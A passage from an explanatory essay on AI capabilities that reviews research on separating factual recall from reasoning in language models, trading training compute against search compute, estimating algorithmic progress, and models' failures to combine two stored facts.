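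Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For a weight matrix W, which is a table of parameters, they computed two sets of directions: vⱼ for the signals that enter the matrix and uᵢ for the error signals that training sends back to it. Each pair has an estimated curvature, the product λᵢμⱼ of the two directions' strengths. They kept the set S of pairs with the highest curvature, up to 60 per cent of the total, and removed the rest:

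W_edited = Σ over (i, j) in S of (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ

They made this edit in the feed-forward parts of three late layers. These parts process each token position separately. The table gives percentage scores before and after the edit.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Trivia questions from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
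| The same kind of question with a source page supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| School arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4 | 39.6 |
| Logical deduction about five objects | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Computer science questions (MMLU-Pro) | 26.1 | 26.3 |

The edit almost eliminated recitation and weakened recall of facts, but it preserved logic. The improvement on true/false expressions may be noise, since the spacing of the scores implies a test of 250 questions, which makes the 4.8-point gain only 12 more correct answers. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

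Surprisingly, the edit reduces arithmetic scores by a larger share than most factual recall scores. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out flocks of 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorised the sums or used narrow, specialised directions for exact calculation, but their experiment can't distinguish the two. They also acknowledge that rarely used directions may contain precise and sophisticated mechanisms instead of rote answers.

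The edit also harmed recall of some facts more than others. The model's accuracy at naming company chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to how often each kind of fact appears in training data, though their ranking of facts by frequency is only approximate. The edit therefore seems to separate abilities by how widely the model uses the parameters behind them. This overlaps with the division between knowledge and reasoning, but it groups common facts with logic, and arithmetic with obscure facts.

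The result is also only a single dissociation. Removing the high-curvature directions instead would probably not produce the reverse dissociation, because the model relies on them for every kind of text.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues repeated the experiment in small models whose memorised content they had planted themselves (*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, October 2026). They trained an image classifier on standard photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorise. They then kept only the highest-curvature directions in one layer at a time. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30 per cent. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together, so no choice of directions separated them.

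The separation also depends on the data used to measure curvature. Bernstein and colleagues gave false labels to 10 per cent of the photographs. Curvature measured on correctly labelled examples separated the real task from the false labels across the whole network. When the sample included the false labels, some separation remained in individual layers, but not across the whole network.

A similar effect appeared in a small language-type model that had to infer a numerical rule from examples in its input. During training it first learned to infer new rules, then memorised the rules in its training set and got worse at new ones. Removing low-curvature directions from a feed-forward part of the network recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but worsened performance on the memorised ones. The same operation on the neighbouring attention part, which moves information between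 positions in the text, worsened both. This supports a separation between memorising and generalising, but a network that has memorised noise is a poor model of one that has learned historical facts.

Engineers have begun to treat low-curvature directions as safe for making changes to a model. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines corrections to these directions to preserve a language model's other abilities, and *CurvDelta* (2026) uses them to teach a model new material and to make it unlearn old material. Under *CurvDelta*'s approximation, changing one layer does at most ½κ‖ΔW‖² of harm, where κ is the highest curvature in the permitted directions and ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared parameter changes. This limit applies only to the data that the engineer chose to protect. If that data contains little arithmetic or few obscure facts, the results from OLMo-2 suggest that the low-curvature directions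 may be the ones the model relies on for them.

### The search for the opposite damage

One study does report a double dissociation. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. They looked for components that were more active on either recall or reasoning questions, then disabled each group in turn.

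| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall group | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning group | −3% | −14% |
| Random group of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This is the right pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The test had 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, so each of the large drops amounts to four or five answers. Some of the reasoning questions don't clearly require reasoning. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and has to say which continent Paris is in. A model could answer that from memory. In their summary, Fartale and colleagues claim a consistent pattern across three families of models, but they describe experiments on only one model and list the other two families as future work. They also describe early layers as specialised for recall and late layers for reasoning, but their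 list of consistently specialised layers has layers 1 and 2 under reasoning and layers 19 and 25 under recall.

Another candidate for the missing half comes from Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles*. A weight matrix amplifies some directions more than others, by factors called singular values. Luan and colleagues exaggerated or evened out these differences in five Llama and Qwen models, using a single setting α. If m is the geometric mean of a matrix's singular values, each value σ becomes:

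σ_new = m × (σ/m)^(1+α)

At α = 0.2, a value four times the mean rises to about 5.3 times the mean, and a value a quarter of the mean falls to about 0.19 times the mean. Negative settings move the values closer together. Across 118 sets of questions, strongly exaggerating the differences between values more reliably harmed language understanding and deduction, while moderately reducing those differences sometimes improved factual scores.

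This points toward a double dissociation, since here deduction is more fragile than recall. But the effects varied strongly between model families and benchmarks, and no setting cleanly removed deduction while leaving recall intact. Evening-out also raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 32.4 to 55.1 per cent when the model had to answer without writing out its steps. That loosely fits the idea that arithmetic depends on minor directions, though weak amplification and low curvature are different properties. The higher score also comes from the best of nine settings, chosen using the same test, so some of the gain may be luck.

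Separability may also differ between models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that disabled the components language models use to judge other answers and tested whether the models could still complete factual sentences. Gemma-3 was the only family in which this hurt recall more than disabling random components did. The paper classes Qwen2.5-7B, the size and family that Fartale and colleagues used, as comparatively modular, so even a solid double dissociation in that model might not carry over to others.

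### Trading model size against training data

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly 6pt arithmetic operations, where p is the number of parameters and t is the number of tokens. A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion.

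In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues asked whether the best balance between parameters and training data is the same for every skill. They trained models of between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest, and measured how well each model predicted the correct answers in 19 datasets of knowledge questions and programming tasks. For a given budget, the best models for knowledge questions had more parameters than is usually recommended, while the best models for programming were trained on more data.

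The training text alone could have caused this difference, since about 58 per cent of it was rich in facts and only 20 per cent was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the proportions, with factual text ranging from 22 to 85 per cent and code from 11 to about 84 per cent. Raising the share of relevant text increased the best model size for both skills. At equal shares, the best model size was still substantially larger for knowledge than for code. The two sizes matched only when the training text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material. Because of the cost, Roberts and colleagues ran this check only at the smallest compute budget.

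Their explanation is that facts are harder to compress. A model can replace a thousand examples of a loop in Python with one general pattern, but no pattern can produce the birthdays of a thousand politicians. Consistent with this explanation, the programming tests that included more, and therefore rarer, languages needed larger models, much as knowledge questions do.

Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. But programming also requires a lot of knowledge, such as the names of functions, and other kinds of reasoning may scale differently. A difference in the best model size also doesn't imply separate mechanisms. Similarly, a hard disk stores text and photographs in the same way, even though text compresses much better.

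### Tracing answers to training documents

In an earlier study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues put 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

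A document's influence is an estimate of how much more or less likely the answer would have been if training had given that document slightly more weight. Retraining the model for every document would take too much compute, so Ruis and colleagues approximated the effect from three quantities: the change in the parameters that would make the document more likely, the change that would make the answer more likely, and the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the parameters would move.

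For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so the low figures were not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

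The documents that influenced answers to mathematics questions tended to demonstrate a method. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, the top 100 documents included code or equations for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, while documents that influenced the answer to one factual question usually did not influence the answers to others.

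Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers. They acknowledge that the models may instead retrieve worked answers from documents so rare that a sample of 5 million misses them, but they think this is unlikely for such elementary mathematics, partly because the documents they did find were so relevant. Their method covers only the feed-forward parameters and leaves out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

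The phrase "procedural knowledge" weakens the contrast between knowledge and reasoning, since on this account a model reasons by using methods it has stored. The student who memorised the trick of colouring the chessboard did the same. The account is also consistent with the sheep problem, where a plan such as "multiply, multiply again, then add" may come from a widely shared procedure, while the final sum depends on something much narrower.

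Later work turned this observation into a training method. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) studied models trained first on sequences generated by simple algorithms, and found that particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) proposes a short warm-up on such abstract data before ordinary text, with the stated aim of making knowledge and reasoning less entangled, and reports benefits for language, code and mathematics. Better scores are not evidence of less entanglement. Showing that would require damaging models trained with and without the warm-up, and finding that recall and reasoning can be impaired more independently of each other in those that had it.

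### One mechanism or two

These results fit two explanations. A model may have partly separate mechanisms for recall and reasoning. It could also have a single kind of mechanism, a large stock of learned patterns, with tasks differing in how common and how compressible their required patterns are.

In the single-mechanism account, obscure facts are rare and hard to compress, so they take up many parameters, depend on a few specific documents, and rest on directions that most text never uses. Common procedures have the opposite properties. The account also explains why common facts survived the edit in OLMo-2 and arithmetic didn't, as long as exact sums depend on narrow patterns. An account with separate machinery for knowledge and reasoning would have to treat both results as exceptions.

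The weakness of the frequency explanation is that different parts of a network behave differently. Bernstein and colleagues could remove memorised rules from a feed-forward part but not from the attention part beside it. A replicated double dissociation on a large set of questions would be stronger evidence against the explanation, especially if the researchers matched the tasks for frequency by comparing common facts with common procedures, and obscure facts with obscure procedures. If obscure procedures fail together with obscure facts, frequency explains the failures. None of these studies makes that comparison.

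Comparisons between whole models can't replace experiments inside a model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. This doesn't establish that a single mechanism produces the scores, because separate mechanisms can improve together from one model to another.

### Building the separation in

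If trained models don't divide neatly, a developer could try to build one that does. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed a "cognitive core", a small model that would keep the ability to think and look facts up when it needed them. Merullo and colleagues similarly raise the possibility of training smaller models that specialise in reasoning. Results from their edited model give the idea some support. It scored 64.8 per cent on trivia from memory and 72.0 per cent with a source page, recovering much of the accuracy it had lost through editing. The original model gained nothing from the page.

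Small models can also come close to larger ones in mathematics. In Luan and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 46.4 per cent of 500 problems when it could write out its steps, against 50.4 per cent for a model with 8 billion. The comparison doesn't measure how much factual recall the smaller model gives up, so it only partly tests the proposal.

A core that knew too little would also have trouble deciding what to look up. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) found that more than a third of errors on questions that chain two stored facts came from failing to retrieve one of them. A search tool would help only if the model recognised which fact was missing. A calculator could make up for the arithmetic that OLMo-2 lost, but the loss suggests that removing facts may damage other abilities. That risk also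 applies to developers who remove hazardous knowledge from training data.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, trained models to label each step of an answer as recall or reasoning. The labels make the answer easier to inspect, but the same network writes both kinds of step, so they don't necessarily show that recall and reasoning are separate inside the model.

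*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* goes furthest, proposing separate modules for reasoning, purpose and knowledge. The proposal is based on systematicity, the property that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". The paper argues that current networks can behave systematically, but nothing in their design requires it, and developers get the behaviour by adding corrections such as chains of thought. Separate modules are supposed to make systematic behaviour follow from the design.

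The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, whose work is the paper's own main source, showed that a machine can store "John", "loves" and "Mary" as separate symbols, combine them by explicit rules, and still have rules that permit "John loves Mary" but forbid "Mary loves John". Dividing a system into parts therefore doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. A modular design would also need rules that make its reasoning module treat every suitable piece of knowledge alike, and those rules would produce the systematic behaviour that the paper credits to the separation.

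## Compute: the component with a unit

Damaging a network can show that an ability has weakened, but not how much knowledge or reasoning the network lost, because neither has an agreed unit. Compute does have a unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to set a model's parameters. Inference compute is the number the trained model performs while it answers. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Reading or writing a token after training takes about two, because corrections to the parameters no longer have to be calculated. The model with 100 million parameters that took 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to train therefore uses about 2 × 10¹¹ for a 1,000-token answer, so its training run used as many operations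 as 30 million such answers.

### Why compute can be counted

An operation is the same in every model, so an engineer can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, allow for idle time, and get a total without knowing anything about what the model learned. These totals can be added together. Two runs of 10²⁰ operations make 2 × 10²⁰, whereas a second chemistry textbook doesn't double a reader's knowledge of chemistry, since it mostly repeats the first. Outsiders can also estimate how much compute a company uses. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, presents such estimates for five leading developers, but nobody could publish a similar estimate of how much reasoning a company has.

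Even with a unit, researchers must decide which compute to count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments, which helped to produce the released models but don't appear in their training totals.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises the same problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by the researcher Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. But DistilBERT could not have been trained this way without the teacher, and training both models took 103 per cent of the teacher's compute.

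### The amount of compute and the algorithm that spends it

Cotton-Barratt's "capacity for thought" combines compute with the algorithms that use it, but only compute has a unit. A searcher with ten trials to find the right one among Ashby's 1,024 options always succeeds by halving the options each time, but succeeds only about 1 per cent of the time by testing them individually. Both methods use the same amount of compute.

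Performance therefore depends on at least three things, which are what the system knows, how much compute it uses, and how it uses that compute. A developer who doubles the compute knows exactly what has doubled. Improving the search algorithm also increases the capacity for thought, but the developer can find out by how much only by testing the effect on performance.

### Trading preparation for search

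A system can partly make up for having learned less in advance by working out more at answer time, and vice versa. Hans Berliner and Carl Ebeling described this trade-off in 1989 in their work on chess machines, and Newell discussed it more generally in *Unified Theories of Cognition*. On a graph with stored preparation on one axis and search at answer time on the other, the points where a system performs equally well form an equal-performance curve. A human chess master lies toward the preparation end, recognising familiar patterns and examining few continuations, while chess machines of the period lay toward the search end.

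Preparation is hard to measure in chess players, but in programs that learn from their own games, training compute can serve as a countable substitute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used it to measure the exchange in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. An existing program can play perfectly on boards of this size, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo, which gave his scale a meaningful reference point that the ratings for AlphaGo Zero lacked.

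Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points in the range between random and perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. He treats the match as a possible coincidence, but the contest resembles Ashby's picture of intelligence as selection from a pool of candidates.

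Jones then varied the search that each snapshot carried out before a move, from a single position to 512. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a reduction of about 15 times in compute per move, with no loss of strength. If T is training compute and s is compute per move, agents of equal strength lie near the curve

s × T^1.18 = constant

because 10^1.18 is about 15. For a worked example, start with an agent trained on 10¹⁵ operations that searches 450 positions before each move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses Jones's data for one network, gives a cost of about 4.12 million operations per position. If that cost stays the same, Jones's exchange rate implies the following three agents of equal strength.

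| Training compute (operations) | Positions searched per move | Compute per move (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 450 | 1,854 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 30 | 124 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 | 8 million |

Moving from the top row to the middle row takes an extra 9 × 10¹⁵ operations in training and saves about 1.73 × 10⁹ operations per move. The savings make up for the extra training after about 5.2 million moves, or at least 125,000 games. For the next step, this takes about 780 million moves. The mixture that uses the least total compute therefore depends on how often someone will use the agent, which is unrelated to how well it plays.

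Jones had expected compute to be much more effective during play than during training, because a search during play has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve the agent across all the positions it may meet. He was surprised that compute used in one could so easily substitute for compute used in the other.

The exchange between training and search has limits at both ends. An agent can't search fewer than one position, so beyond a certain point more training saves no compute during play. Each snapshot's strength also levels off as its search grows, so more search can't always make up for less training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but the figure of 15 comes only from Hex.

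Comparable figures for language models are less precise. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, use much more compute per answer than conventional models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for pretraining, the initial training on general text. Reasoning models also receive extra training in how to reason, so this figure is not an exchange rate like Jones's.

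A 2026 experiment suggests that extra inference compute can also stop helping language models. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so the point at which their progress levels off is uncertain.

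The same score can therefore result from many mixtures. All three Hex agents have the same rating, but limiting each to a single position would greatly weaken the agent in the top row and barely affect the one in the bottom row. On Cotton-Barratt's definitions, fluid intelligence makes up much more of the top-row agent's rating, while the bottom-row agent's is nearly all crystallized. The same is true of language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. OpenAI's o3, at a high reasoning setting, and xAI's Grok 4 both scored 2.51. That score alone does not show how much of either model's performance came from training and how much from thinking at length.

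### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Economists face a similar problem when they explain growth. They can count workers and machines, but not better methods of production. They therefore estimate how much of the growth in output the additional workers and machines account for, and attribute the rest to productivity. This remainder is called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow.

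AI researchers estimate algorithmic progress in the same way. Suppose a new model reaches a certain score after 10²³ operations of training, and the methods of a year earlier would have needed 6 × 10²³. The new methods have made training six times as efficient. In the simplest version of the model, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as conventional,

C = A × T

where T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is an index of capability. A researcher who knows C and T can divide one by the other to get A. The product is also known as effective compute, since it states how much compute the old methods would have needed.

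The hard part is knowing what the old methods would have achieved with more compute, since usually nobody tried. Ho and colleagues estimated this from families of models that a developer had trained by one recipe at several sizes. They fitted the equation

capability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the value of additional compute and b is the quality of the recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Compute has to grow by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, to raise capability by the same amount, so the training compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold each year.

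The result depends heavily on k. When k is low, extra compute adds little, so it explains less of the observed improvement and leaves more in the residual. The Llama 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of about 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a gain of about 20 times a year. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

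A residual contains everything the researcher did not count, not just algorithms. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho prefers the term "software progress" because he thinks most of the gain may come from better data. In the four-part list, better data belongs under knowledge, while training a model to use long chains of thought improves its reasoning. Subtracting the effect of compute therefore leaves a mixture of the other components.

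The residual can also contain compute. In the Hex example, replacing the agent in the bottom row with the one in the top row would cut training compute by a factor of 100 at equal strength. Someone who counted only training compute would report a hundredfold improvement in algorithms, although both agents use the same algorithm and the replacement searches longer. Estimates that include reasoning models can contain the same error, because these models use more inference compute to reach the same score.

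### Three estimates of different things

Published estimates of the annual gain differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates progress in pretraining over about a decade. Ho and colleagues measured benchmark performance among the most capable models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates how quickly later developers can match a capability someone has already reached.

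| Source | Annual fall in training compute | What stays fixed | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 times | How well a model predicts text | 2012–2023, pretraining only |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) | A score combined from many benchmarks | Most capable models, mostly pretraining |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | A benchmark score that some model has already reached | 2023–2025, including later training |

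Catch-up should usually be faster than progress at the frontier. Once one company has built a capable model, others know it can be done and can train smaller models on its outputs. The estimate of 16 to 60 is therefore more relevant to how quickly a capability will spread than to how quickly the best models will improve.

MIRI's range comes from averaging the same results in two ways, which gave a median of 16 times a year across capability levels and a weighted average of 57. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports rates for individual levels from about 2 to nearly 30,000. A reader thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable. The author replied that he did not trust any particular number either, but that most of the results were still well above 3. His overall guess for the following year was 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure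 would be between 2 and 200.

The estimate of 3 is also questionable because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the estimate may attribute to methods some gains that came from compute, or the reverse. Ho worked on both this estimate and the estimate of 6. Writing for Epoch AI, he gave his best guess for all kinds of training as a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and suggested that his answer might differ on another day.

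None of these figures can measure progress that makes something possible for the first time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition fell by a factor of 44. It also argues that this figure may greatly understate progress, because older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to achieve newer capabilities. A ratio calculated from such an amount would have little meaning.

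### Whether the residual depends on scale

The formula C = A × T assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same amount at every scale. If so, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a researcher can divide the credit for progress between algorithms and compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times, while training compute grew about ten million times over roughly the same period. These gains are about 4.3 and 7 powers of ten, so algorithms would account for 38 per cent of the progress and compute for 62 per cent.

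Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They first ran ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older type of network called an LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested still left the total below 100.

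Training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes revealed the missing gains. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly low standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale because each increase in compute improved it more than it improved the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM, or about 2.1 times a year. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Rebalancing model size and training text accounts for another factor of 3.7, because developers following earlier advice had made their models too large for the amount of text. The value of these two changes depends on scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the gain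 when measured in logarithms.

This is a long extrapolation. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the total considerably. They also ran no experiments on training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged changes in slope negligible, but it relied on published models, whose compute and methods improved together over the years. Even a small controlled experiment is better at separating the two. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay fixed, which is also lower than most other figures.

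If gains depend on scale, the 38 per cent stops being a fact about algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative to the usual formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here a better algorithm helps only a developer who has enough compute to exploit it. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so C is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100, but raising T to 100 while A stays at 100 increases C to 100 × 100 = 10,000. A researcher who used the ordinary formula would divide C by T, find that A had risen from 10 to 100, and report tenfold algorithmic progress although nobody had changed the algorithm. The improvement needed both the algorithm and the compute, so it is hard to divide the credit between them, as with any joint effect.

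The measured rate of progress can also depend on which model researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use only part of the network for each token, a design they treat as twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size. The series therefore shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, but its efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs.

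Scale dependence may partly reflect what researchers have been looking for. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers whose compute was growing quickly had good reason to seek methods that work best at large scale. Developers with a fixed amount might have found methods that make better use of small training runs. If so, the experimental results reflect the algorithms the field happened to develop, and progress under a long shortage of compute could look different. There would still be no fixed split between compute and algorithms, because the algorithms developed would depend partly on how compute grew.

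### GPT-5 and compute as a proxy for capability

Training compute can be a misleading proxy for capability, though laws with compute thresholds use it as one because developers and outsiders can count it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is an example. Earlier GPT models had generally used about a hundred times the compute of their predecessors, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the trend. But Epoch AI concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. OpenAI had taken a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems.

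A ranking by training compute would therefore have put GPT-4.5 first. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, scored 2.65. Using the average k from the Llama models, a gain of 0.56 from compute alone would have required about 28 times as much training compute. Using the k values for individual families, the estimate ranges from 16 to just over 100 times as much.

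That multiple does not measure how much OpenAI's algorithms improved, because GPT-5 also used more inference compute by writing a long chain of thought before answering. Any help it had from earlier models' outputs would also be missing from its own training total. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 shows how misleading such calculations can be. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho notes for Epoch AI that a fivefold gain in a month works out at a 5¹²-fold gain in a year, or about 244 million-fold, and doubts that this is real progress.

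OpenAI doesn't publish the exact figures, so the comparison with GPT-4.5 is an estimate. If it is right, training compute can't reliably rank models built by different methods, but that doesn't mean compute has stopped mattering. Across the models that Ho and colleagues studied, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. A developer who keeps the same method can still expect a larger training run to produce a better model, though doubling compute should raise capability by only about 0.12 on a scale where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 apart.

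## Integration: a component or a relation between components

A model can store the right facts, reason well and have plenty of compute, but still fail because it doesn't combine them on a problem. This is a failure of integration, the last item on the informal list. Integration can mean joining stored items within a model, as when two facts together give a third, or connecting the model to memory, tools and other models. Engelbart thought organisation was the most likely source of a system's intelligence, but that doesn't imply organisation is a component that a developer could increase separately from the others.

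### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires two facts. John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the answer to the first part (Lennon, the "bridge") is the starting point for the second. A language model may give each fact when asked for it separately, yet answer wrongly when it has to name the spouse straight away.

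In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure, the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets both separate facts right:

gap = (both facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both facts right)

Suppose a model can supply both facts needed for 60 out of 100 questions, but correctly answers only 36 of those 60 when it has to combine the facts. The gap is the 24 failures divided by 60, or 40 per cent. The other 40 questions are excluded because the model may fail them only for lack of a fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models, but that later studies gave mixed evidence about how far models combine facts without writing out the steps.

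A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined separate facts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may have seen her name near "United States" often enough to guess. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined facts they knew in roughly 80 per cent of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year.

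This spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that integration is a quantity a model has. A model's success at joining facts evidently depends on whether the question is about countries or years, while its parameter count does not. Years may just be harder to retrieve without writing them down, but then the score measures retrieval of the facts as well as the joining.

To rule out lucky associations, Balesni and colleagues trained four models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data included the two-hop answers for 450 other trios of names, so the models had examples of the skill. On 243 new trios, the models could recall the separate facts and usually combine them in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance without one.

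But the same paper reports successes under slightly different conditions. Models could combine two invented facts without written steps if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the question itself. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. In that experiment, Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the language's creator. It knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. If it knew both facts in every question it got right, it combined them in about 30 per cent of the questions where it knew both, a gap of about 70 per cent. Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference, and left the explanation to later work.

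### Why stored facts fail to meet

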